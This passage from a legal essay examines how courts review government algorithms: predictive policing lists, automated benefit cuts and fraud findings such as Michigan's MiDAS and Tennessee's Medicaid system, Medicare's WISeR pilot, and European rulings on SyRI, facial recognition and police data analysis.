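If police used this model to visit all 400 people every week, cite them for minor violations and question their relatives, they would burden about 284 people who were not going to shoot anyone or be shot. To justify that, police would have to show that less burdensome measures, such as a single visit with an offer of help, would not prevent as much violence.

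The Constitution sometimes lets the government restrict people because of what they might do. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law allowing judges to jail dangerous defendants before trial. But the law applied only to people already charged with serious crimes, gave them a lawyer and a prompt hearing, and required prosecutors to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence. Pasco County's list offered none of these protections, and it affected parents who nobody had predicted would commit a crime.

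Extra patrols raise far fewer of these problems. Even a modest improvement in choosing where to send them may be worthwhile, since police have to patrol somewhere anyway. The objection is stronger if officers use the forecast as a reason to stop people who happen to be there, or if the data make past racial disparities in policing look like a neutral prediction.

### Forecasts and hunches

The police have a good case for forecasting crime. Studies of large American cities have found that about half of crime occurs on roughly 5 percent of street segments. Extra patrols in such places can reduce crime rather than just move it to nearby streets. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), a Fourth Circuit case about men stopped near gunfire in Richmond, Virginia, Judge Wilkinson argued in dissent that residents of violent neighborhoods need the protection this kind of policing provides.

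Without forecasts, officers would also rely more on their own judgment, which can be wrong very often. The trial judge in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) reviewed data on 4.4 million stops. Officers had frisked people in about half of them and found a weapon in only 1.5 percent of those frisks. A 2016 study by Sharad Goel and colleagues used similar New York records to model which stops for suspected weapons were likely to turn up a weapon. Officers could have found most of the weapons by making only the 6 percent of stops that the model ranked highest.

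Because of that result, the tailoring argument usually made against predictive policing can also support it. If a model lets police find most of the same weapons while stopping far fewer people, it may be the less burdensome alternative. A court that rejected every forecast could leave people with more intrusive policing based on hunches. But Goel's model assessed stops using what officers had seen at the time, such as a suspicious bulge, so it offers little support for visiting someone at home because of old arrests.

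Critics of forecasting reply that a department can at least question an officer about a hunch, but the department may have no record of the hunch. The New York figures exist because officers had to fill out a form after each stop, even when they found nothing. A scoring system can make such records easier to keep but does not guarantee that an agency will keep them, as the missing hit rates for the Border Patrol's stops show.

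Pasco County moved in the other direction in January 2023, when the sheriff's office began identifying "focused offenders", people with a pattern of criminal behavior who were currently affecting crime in the area. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that the new program used no objective scoring but still allowed visits. Dropping the points may have removed some unfair criteria, such as being a witness, but also made it harder to check why deputies had chosen someone. A court reviewing either program should ask for records of whom deputies visited, why they chose those people, and what the visits prevented.

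## Automated benefit decisions

A disabled woman whose agency cuts her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 can easily prove an injury, because she knows which agency made the cut, when, and by how much. But courts will almost never apply strict scrutiny to the cut, because the Constitution gives nobody a fundamental right to public assistance. Her main protection is procedural due process, which has helped stop several bad systems, usually after they had harmed thousands of people.

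### Why welfare rules get the most lenient test

In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Maryland program that calculated each poor family's needs but capped the monthly grant at about $250, however many children the family had. The state calculated that one family with eight children needed $296.15. The Court upheld the cap under rational-basis review because the state could reasonably have wanted to encourage parents to work. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the problems of public assistance "are not the business of this Court". *Dandridge v. Williams (1970)*, an entry in an online history of legal aid, says the decision abruptly ended a run of victories for poor people. A year later, the Court applied the same test to federal disability benefits in *Richardson v. Belcher*.

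Most benefit formulas would easily pass rational-basis review. If a formula gives two equally disabled people different hours of care because their scores fall just on either side of a cutoff, the state can answer that it had to set a cutoff somewhere. The secret teacher ratings in Houston also passed this test.

Agencies sometimes lose even when courts don't apply strict scrutiny. A federal law denied disability benefits to some children born outside marriage after a parent became disabled, which the government said would prevent false claims. In *Jimenez v. Weinberger* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government because false claims were just as possible for children whom the law did cover. Someone flagged by a fraud model could try the same argument, though it would be weaker for groups that the law does not specially protect.

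### Benefit rules that did get strict scrutiny

A benefit rule can trigger strict scrutiny if it burdens another right or singles out a protected group. The one-year waiting periods in *Shapiro v. Thompson* burdened the right to travel between states. Connecticut, for example, had refused aid to Vivian Thompson because she had recently moved from Massachusetts.

The states in *Shapiro* had some of the same aims that agencies now give for automation. The U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case lists budget planning, an objective test of residency, and preventing people from collecting benefits in two places. The Court accepted that states may fight fraud, but pointed out that an agency could prevent double payments with a letter or phone call to the other state instead of refusing benefits to every newcomer for a year.

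*Sherbert v. Verner*, the case about Saturday work, concerned a burden on religion. The Court later narrowed its protection of religious claimants in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), which let Oregon deny unemployment pay to two drug counselors fired for taking peyote in a religious ceremony. The Court distinguished *Sherbert* partly because South Carolina officials had decided case by case whether someone had good cause to refuse work. Automation could therefore weaken a religious claim. If a program applies one rule to everyone without exception, the state can argue that *Smith* governs, whereas a caseworker's power to excuse people brings the case closer to *Sherbert*.

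In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an Arizona law that required noncitizens to have lived in the United States for 15 years before they could get certain disability benefits. Carmen Richardson, a lawful resident from Mexico who had lived in the country for about 13 years, became disabled and could not get them. The Court treated noncitizens as a protected class and ruled for her. A state model that raised people's fraud scores for being noncitizens would face the same test, but Congress has much more freedom to treat noncitizens differently. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Court let Congress require them to live in the country for five years before enrolling in part of Medicare.

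Saving money did not justify the rules in any of these cases. Excluding any group saves money, so the savings are not a reason to exclude newcomers or noncitizens in particular. An agency that automates to cut costs would have the same difficulty justifying a model that singled out one of these groups.

### What due process requires

Due process protects benefits even though they are not a fundamental right. When a law grants a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, a person already receiving it has a property interest in keeping it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting them off, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. The agency also had to give its reasons in advance.

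The balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs three factors:

- What the person stands to lose.
- How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help.
- What that safeguard would cost the government in money and effort.

George Eldridge lost under this test. The Court held that the government could stop his disability payments before giving him a full hearing, partly because the payments did not depend on financial need and partly because the decision rested largely on medical reports.

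An automated cut in care hours looks more like *Goldberg* on the first factor, because an agency can repay missed cash but can't make up for a day when no one helped a person out of bed. The second factor depends on what went wrong. If a nurse recorded that a woman can bathe alone when she can't, a hearing should catch the mistake, provided the agency has shown her the nurse's answers. If the programmers left her illness out of the formula, a hearing officer who runs the same formula will get the same wrong result, so she needs access to the formula and someone who can check it.

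To illustrate the third factor, suppose a state cuts 1,000 people's care by 24 hours a week, at $20 an hour, and a tenth of the cuts are mistakes. Keeping everyone's hours in place during an eight-week appeal would cost $3.84 million. If the state instead cuts the hours before the appeal is decided, 100 people each go without 192 hours of help they should have had. Providing details such as the nurse's answers costs far less, since a computer can print them in the letter. A court would probably require the state to provide those details and a chance to appeal before the cut. Medicaid rules already generally let people who appeal promptly keep their services while they wait.

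### Idaho, Arkansas, Michigan and Tennessee

The main cases show how much the legal ground affects the remedy.

| Case | Scale | Ground for the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho | A class of about 4,000 people | Federal due process | Settlement requiring a new formula |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas | One recipient's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 | State rules on public notice | Order blocking the formula |
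| *Bauserman*, Michigan | More than 40,000 wrong fraud findings by the system as a whole | State due process | $20 million settlement |
| *A.M.C. v. Smith*, Tennessee | More than 179,000 people received defective notices | Federal due process, Medicaid and disability law | Ruling for the class, remedy left open |

In Idaho, a statistical formula set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell by 20 or 30 percent, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine it, they found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible before fitting the formula to the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The ruling applied due process to the formula's design as well as to notices and hearings, because a hearing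 on one person's case could not fix a formula built on bad data.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment about home care with an algorithm. This cut the weekly care hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32. The software mishandled cerebral palsy and left out diabetes problems. An assessor also recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the state had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The court did not have to decide whether the hours were fair. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018.

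In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system for processing claims and finding fraud. MiDAS checked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers reported. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over every week, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have earned wages while collecting benefits. It then sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could determine that the claimant had committed fraud, and the agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount.

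A later state review found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 findings that involved staff. The lower error rate may partly reflect differences in the cases staff handled. Even so, with 44 percent of those findings wrong, just adding a person to the process would not have solved the problem.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim against agency officials go forward but rejected the claimants' equal protection claim. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people whose money the agency had wrongly seized could seek damages under the state constitution. That decision led to the settlement. The agency had already stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015.

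Tennessee's system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, decides who keeps Medicaid coverage. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of August 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the system had failed to load data showing that some disabled people still qualified. The state also merged the records of DiJuana Davis's family with those of another family that had the same case number. It then mailed letters meant for her to the wrong address and ended coverage for her and her five children when she did not reply. She missed an operation the state had already approved. The state could not tell which other families it had mixed up, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

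Until December 2022, the state's termination letters cited 95 pages of rules instead of the rule that applied. Officials knew this was wrong but put other software changes first. The state also closed some appeals without a hearing if it saw no valid factual dispute. Judge Crenshaw held that the citation and the appeals policy violated due process. He rejected several other claims for lack of proof and excluded the plaintiffs' expert, who had relied on documents and cases that their side had chosen.

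The ruling was a large victory, but it did not itself order the state to restore anyone's coverage. That September, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) clarified that the decision was neither final nor appealable. The Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* page says the judge sent the parties to mediation. The problem may extend well beyond Tennessee, since WPLN's *Explained* reports that about 25 states use similar Deloitte systems.

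### Medicare's AI experiment

The largest current dispute concerns WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states on January 1, 2026. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including some spinal injections. Private companies review the requests and may use AI. Officials say the reviews can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients complain of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

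The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to payment. Hanson also describes two safeguards in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

Letters from Medicare officials to the companies show serious failures in the first three months. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting decision letters, some for up to 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters do not show how individual patients fared, but 16 Washington hospitals said that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks.

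In Texas, the companies approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, so physicians approved more than half of the requests that did not pass the first time. Their review evidently matters, but the figures cover one state for a short period, and some requests may have failed at first only because they lacked paperwork.

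In the best-known lawsuit over WISeR, EFF seeks only records (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2026), so the court has not yet had to decide whether WISeR is constitutional. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages in October.

A due process claim would be harder to win here than in the care-hours cases. In *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that injured workers had no property interest in payment for treatment that nobody had yet found reasonable and necessary. Medicare also covers only care that meets such a standard. Patients might have more success challenging how the companies are paid. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Court let private insurers' hearing officers decide Medicare claims because the officers had no financial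 stake in denying them. WISeR contractors do have such a stake, though the clinician review and the loss of payment after a successful appeal reduce it.

Congress may act before a judge does. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding the program. The stopgap law that keeps the program running expires on December 11.

### What strict scrutiny would have added in Michigan

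If strict scrutiny had applied to MiDAS, Michigan would have had to show that it needed to accuse people this way. Preventing fraud could have counted as a compelling interest if the agency had documented its losses. The system would almost certainly have failed on tailoring, because several less harmful designs were available. Staff could have called the employer about a discrepancy, much as the Court suggested in *Shapiro*. The agency could have mailed its questions instead of leaving them in dormant accounts, or treated silence as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of guilt.

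The agency could also have tested the system before using it. If investigators had checked 100 automated findings by hand and the true error rate was 85 percent, they would almost certainly have found more than 70 mistakes. Due process let claimants challenge what happened to them, but strict scrutiny would have given the agency a reason to compare designs before it accused anyone. *Ledgerwood* shows a more modest way to get some of that benefit, because outsiders can look for mistakes in a formula that an agency must publish in advance.

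The main objection to strict scrutiny here is cost. Before the pandemic, Tennessee handled about 400,000 Medicaid applications a year, 100,000 renewals a month and 200,000 other eligibility checks a month. At one staff hour each, these roughly four million decisions a year would take about 2,000 full-time workers. Automation can also help applicants; Tennessee's system often approves people overnight. If judges demanded proof that every formula was the least burdensome possible, agencies might keep slow manual systems, and people who qualify would wait longer for help.

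The objection is much weaker for fraud accusations. Spending an hour reviewing each of Michigan's 40,195 automated findings would have taken about 20 staff-years, or ten or eleven investigators over the 23 months. The agency could have kept automating routine approvals and used that time to review the cases of people it was about to penalize. This supports requiring an agency to compare designs before it automates accusations or terminations, but it is a poor argument for applying strict scrutiny to every benefit formula, which would let judges control the spending choices that *Dandridge* left to legislatures.

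### When a benefit system affects expression or privacy

A benefits agency can trigger strict scrutiny if it uses people's opinions against them. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California required veterans who wanted a property tax exemption to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court ruled for the veterans who refused, because the state had made them prove their innocence to avoid a penalty on speech. A model that treated protest posts as a sign of fraud would raise a similar problem, particularly if claimants had to prove that the flag was wrong.

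Social media can also contain ordinary evidence about a claimant's disability. In 2019 the Social Security Administration said it was studying whether staff who decide disability claims should use it. If a man who says he can't walk posts a video of himself carrying a banner for three miles, an agency can consider the walking and ignore the banner's message. But a program that searches mainly for protest videos would find protesters who exaggerate their disabilities while missing other people who do, such as golfers. That pattern would be evidence that the agency was targeting opinion.

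Privacy claims are harder to win. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York end a mother's welfare payments because she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. If the state can require a home visit, a claimant will have trouble arguing that the Constitution forbids comparing her wage and bank records. Pooling data from many agencies reveals more than one visit does, and a Dutch court stopped the SyRI fraud system partly for that reason. American courts, however, have no settled constitutional test for such pooling.

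The purpose of data sharing may matter more than its scale. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred the federal health department from giving immigration agents Medicaid data on people in 20 states, because the government had not adequately explained its change of policy. In December he allowed the department to share basic details such as addresses. Both rulings rested on administrative law, so the states did not have to show that anyone had lost a fundamental right, and the government did not have to prove that it had chosen the least intrusive way to find people.

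## Other standards: proportionality, statutes and bans

Under European human rights law, police who scan a woman's face on the street interfere with her private life, and that is enough for a court to require them to justify the scan. She does not also have to show a burden on her speech. The court then applies proportionality, which is more flexible than strict scrutiny and sometimes harder for the government to pass. American legislatures can write strict scrutiny into a statute, require agencies to get permission before they use a system, or ban the system.

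### The steps of proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government that interferes with it must first show that it acted under public rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. It must then show that the interference was proportionate. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a case about facial recognition in Wales, the Court of Appeal used a standard set of four questions:

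1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served the aim without "unacceptably compromising" it?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the community's interests?

The third question resembles the least-restrictive-means rule, except that the less restrictive option can be somewhat less effective. In the festival example, a European judge could decide that scanning only the north gate does not unacceptably compromise the aim, even though it finds four or five fewer wanted people.

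Under the fourth question, a court can strike down a measure that works even if no milder one could replace it. The usual wording of strict scrutiny includes no such question, although Fallon's balancing version comes close.

Courts have applied these ideas to AI and police databases in five notable rulings.

| Ruling | System | Result | Part that secrecy played |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Scoring people for welfare and tax fraud | Government lost | Decisive, because nobody outside could check the model |
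| *Bridges*, Wales, 2020 | Scanning crowds for people on a watchlist | Police lost on three of five grounds | Some, because the vendor withheld details of its training data |
| Hesse and Hamburg, Germany, 2023 | Linking police databases | Governments lost | Some, because results that are hard to trace make the intrusion worse |
| *Glukhin v. Russia*, 2023 | Identifying and finding a protester | Government lost | It affected the proof of what happened |
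| *Thompson and Carlo*, London, 2026 | Scanning crowds for people on a watchlist | Police won | Little |

### Police data analysis in Germany

The German states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws letting the police link separate databases and search them for connections between people. Police in Hesse used the hessenDATA platform thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. Palantir, an American data company, provides the software, according to Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023).

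According to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the laws had a legitimate aim, preventing serious crime. The software could help, and no less intrusive method would have worked equally well. The laws failed only at the last step of the proportionality test, because they let the police analyze unlimited data by almost any method before there was any identifiable danger. The court held that such a deep intrusion requires specific signs of a threat to something as important as life or liberty. It voided Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep its own until September 30, 2023, at the latest, on stricter conditions that included a written explanation for each use.

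Strict scrutiny, read literally, might have been easier for these laws to satisfy. Preventing serious crime is a compelling interest, and the court had found no milder method that worked as well. An American challenger would have had to argue that the laws were overinclusive because they covered people with no link to any crime.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated police data analysis as an interference with the rights of everyone whose data went into it, including people the police had not singled out. It reasoned that the harder it is to retrace the links that software generates, the more serious the interference, and so the stronger the state's reason must be. The court judged the states' laws by what they would have permitted, including self-learning systems and predictions about dangerous individuals, rather than by the limits of their current software.

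Legislators can reduce the justification required by limiting the data and methods the police may use. The court said a program may need much less justification if it only identifies dangerous places and generates no information about people. A map of likely burglaries would therefore be far easier to defend than a list of people like Pasco County's.

### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, combined records from tax, benefits, immigration and other agencies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including housing, debts and work. A model gave points for each risk indicator, and a total above a threshold could lead to a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating. Officials could keep the report for two years without telling the person. The government had used SyRI only in neighborhoods it considered problem districts.

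In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem, costing between half a billion and a billion euros by the government's uncontested figures. The government said the model was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but it refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might then change their behavior to avoid detection.

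The court therefore could not tell whether the government's description was right, or whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. It ruled that the law was not "transparent and verifiable" enough to be proportionate, and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The judges did not demand full publication in every case, because they accepted that other safeguards could make up for secrecy, but they criticized the lack of any independent review before a project began.

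The ruling was more lenient than strict scrutiny in one respect. The challengers argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, and the court replied that the government did not have to show in advance that the system was effective. An American court applying strict scrutiny would probably have asked for evidence that the system caught fraud.

Two authors who joined the SyRI lawsuit were turned away, much as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* were, because they could not show any concrete connection between the system and their own lives. But Dutch law lets organizations sue for the interests they exist to protect, so several civil rights groups could continue, and they won without having to identify anyone SyRI had scored.

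### The protester with the cardboard figure

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Someone posted pictures on the messaging service Telegram. The police identified Glukhin in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

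Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because the pictures did not name him, the police never explained how they had found him so quickly, and the government did not deny using the technology. The missing records therefore counted against the government even at the first step, where they usually count against plaintiffs in American cases. Glukhin's task was easier than that of the observers in Maine, because he wanted compensation for a past arrest and did not have to predict what officers would do next.

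In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights required a strong justification for facial recognition and the strongest for its live use. The court found that Russia had no "pressing social need" to use the technology to find Glukhin, because he had committed a minor offense, blocked nobody and damaged nothing. It awarded him €9,800 for the harm and €6,400 in legal costs.

The court declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. Gabrielli (2025), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, notes that the ruling was the first of its kind by an international court and that critics have faulted its limited ambition. The criticism seems fair with regard to crowds, because the ruling protects a peaceful protester whom the police picked out but contains much less about the thousands of commuters whose faces the same cameras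 processed.

### Crowds in Cardiff and London

Edward Bridges was not on a watchlist, but he was near two places in Cardiff where South Wales Police had set up facial recognition, a shopping street in December 2017 and a defense trade fair in March 2018. The system would have deleted his data almost at once. The press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), estimates that the force scanned about 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments, against watchlists of 400 to 800 people.

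Bridges won mainly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The watchlist could include "persons where intelligence is required", which the court thought could cover anyone of interest to the police.

He also won because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, as a British equality statute required. The vendor described its training data in general terms but said the details were commercially sensitive. An officer reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias. But he didn't know the race or sex of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted their data. This protected their privacy but made it impossible to check the error rates. The court said the police still had to have the software tested.

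Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The Court of Appeal thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him negligible. His lawyers argued that the judges should also consider the effect on everyone else in the crowd, but the court answered that "it is not a question of simple multiplication", because a negligible effect remains negligible however many people experience it.

Under that reasoning, half a million scans would count no more than one, which would remove the best argument against scanning crowds. By contrast, the US Supreme Court in *Bonta* objected to the number of donors whose names California collected. But the remark may have little authority. Bridges had already won on other grounds, and the court in his case accepted that a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two deployments, might require judges to consider everyone affected.

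The next major case challenged a general policy, but it did not settle the point. Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence, near London Bridge in 2024 after cameras matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he would not give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted that September. They argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, not that the scanning was disproportionate.

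The court rejected the claim on April 21, 2026. According to its summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition only at crime hotspots, at places linked to missing people, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Officers must also consider whether each deployment could discourage lawful protest. The court considered this a real safeguard, even though the police do the assessment themselves.

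The judges refused to consider an expert's reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked, because neither subject was relevant to whether the rules were clear enough. Under strict scrutiny, those reports would have been among the most important evidence in the case. LBC reported that Thompson said he would try to challenge the ruling.

Two months later the police announced that they would install cameras on structures such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that during a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. That is one arrest for about every 2,700 people. No English court has yet decided whether that ratio is acceptable when everyone who passed the cameras is counted.

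### Writing strict scrutiny into a statute

A legislature can require strict scrutiny by statute, without waiting for judges to extend it. Congress did so in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires strict scrutiny whenever the federal government substantially burdens religious practice, even through a rule that applies to everyone. More than half the states have since adopted similar laws.

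A statute can also provide remedies that the Constitution may not. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), Muslim men said that FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List for refusing to inform on their communities. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act let them sue the agents personally for damages.

Montana used nearly the same formula in 2025 for a different purpose. Its Right to Compute Act says that government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This protects people who use software but not those on whom the government uses it. A company that makes face-matching programs could try to use the law against a new regulation, but someone the police scanned with the company's product could not use it against the police. The state can still forbid its own police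 to use the product, since that would not restrict private computing.

A statute could change the standard courts apply to government AI, but copying the Religious Freedom Restoration Act and replacing "religion" with "privacy" would not be enough. Challengers would still have to prove a substantial burden, and many religious claims fail at that step. Legislators could avoid this problem by specifying that identifying people at a political event or a place of worship always counts as a substantial burden.

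They would also have to change what the government must justify. The religious freedom law requires it to justify the burden on a particular person, as *O Centro* shows, which is impossible for a crowd of strangers. A better rule would make the police justify each deployment, including its location, length and watchlist size.

Congress could not let people without a concrete injury enforce such a rule in federal court, because *TransUnion* requires that injury even when a statute creates a right to sue. Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, so a state could let civil rights groups sue, as the Netherlands does. A state could also require agencies to log every search and test every model, and tell judges to count missing logs or tests against the agency.

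The main objection is that almost any use of software might end up in court. If the law covered every license plate search, a detective looking for a stolen car would need a compelling interest. Limiting the law to political events, places of worship and similar settings would avoid most of this problem but leave ordinary streets under other rules.

### Rules that apply before deployment

A lawsuit usually begins after a system has already processed thousands of people. Other rules make an agency stop, explain or ask permission first.

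| Rule | People nobody has identified | A model nobody can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act limit on records | Forbids some records of them, but they must discover a record to sue over it | Does not address how the software works |
| Federal guidance on high-impact AI | Requires officials to assess the effects on them | Requires testing before use |
| Warrant | A judge reviews the search, but nobody speaks for them | The judge may never hear about error rates |
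| Local approval | They can object at a public meeting | The council can refuse to buy it |
| Ban | Protects them all equally | Nobody needs to explain it |

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorizes the record or it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". In a useful precedent for people filmed in a crowd, *Albright v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that this ban could apply to a videotape of a meeting between employees and managers, even if the agency had not filed the tape under anyone's name.

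Courts disagree about how far the law enforcement exception reaches. The FBI had kept a 2004 memo on Eric Garris, who ran an antiwar website, partly because agents misread a message in which he reported a threat against his site. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ordered the FBI to delete the memo because it no longer served any law enforcement activity. The D.C. Circuit had earlier allowed agencies to keep a record that was pertinent when they made it. The Ninth Circuit's reading would make it very hard to justify keeping a peaceful observer's photograph for 15 years. But the Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect most of the visa holders in *UAW v. State Department*. It also does not cover local police.

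In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their effects, monitoring them and giving people a way to appeal. Officials can grant waivers, and the guidance excludes national security systems. An agency may also argue that an officer's judgment, rather than the app, was the principal basis for a stop. Nobody can sue to enforce the guidance, but the documents it requires could be valuable evidence in a lawsuit. Records of an agency's error rates and the alternatives it rejected would make it much easier for either side to argue whether the system was narrowly tailored.

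Warrant rules can include requirements similar to narrow tailoring. Since 1968, federal law has required officers who want a wiretap to explain why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. They must also limit what they record, and the people named in the order normally receive notice afterward. Under a similar rule for facial recognition, police would have to explain why they could not find a suspect by showing his picture to witnesses. Notice is harder, because police cannot write to everyone in a crowd without first identifying them. They could instead publish the time and place of each scan.

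Montana's 2023 facial recognition law generally requires a warrant for a face search. Massachusetts requires only a court order based on the search's relevance to an investigation. Both rules suit a search for one suspect better than a scan of everyone, which would raise the same dispute as geofence warrants.

Local approval rules require police to get the city council's approval for new surveillance tools. San Diego adopted such a rule in 2022, after the controversy over its streetlight cameras. The following year, the police asked to bring the cameras back and add license plate readers, and the council approved the plan over the objections of the city's privacy board. Residents still learned what the police wanted and why, which a court would otherwise have had to piece together years later.

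A ban is the simplest rule to apply when nobody can identify the people affected, because no one has to prove that she in particular was scanned. But police can get around a ban through other agencies. In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there had since asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them. A ban on "use" should therefore also cover asking anyone else to run a search.

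A complete ban also stops the police from using facial recognition to search for the man who stabbed a marcher. Gabrielli points out that the European Union's AI Act does not completely ban police facial recognition in public places. It prohibits live identification there except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. These permitted uses generally require approval from a judge or independent authority. The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or characteristics. These rules settle in advance much of the balancing that judges did case by case in *Glukhin* and *Bridges*.

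### Who should do the balancing

Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *How Rights Went Wrong* (2021) that American courts focus too much on which rights deserve strong protection and too little on how badly the government has harmed someone. For example, a town had to pass strict scrutiny to regulate a church's signs, while a state that used an automated formula to cut a disabled woman's care by 24 hours a week would need only a conceivable reason for the formula. Proportionality would at least require a judge to consider how the cut affected her.

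Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar argument in *Reed*. He wrote that content discrimination should often serve as a warning sign rather than automatically trigger strict scrutiny. He would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to what the rule achieved.

Defenders of fixed levels of scrutiny answer that balancing protects people least when they need it most. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), a gun case, Justice Scalia argued against Breyer that a right isn't much of a guarantee if judges can decide each time whether it is worth enforcing. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi argued in 1985 that courts should design free speech rules for the worst periods, when judges feel the same fears as everyone else. *Bridges* gives this side some support, since the court used balancing and gave almost no weight to half a million scans.

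Fixed levels of scrutiny have not always constrained judges either. In *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court promised "the most rigid scrutiny" and then deferred to the military. In *Paxton*, it avoided strict scrutiny by choosing a lower level. Greene's supporters can fairly say that judges balance anyway and should do so openly. That argument is most persuasive for benefits, where the alternative is almost no review, and less persuasive for surveillance of protests, because people need to know the rule before they decide whether to march.

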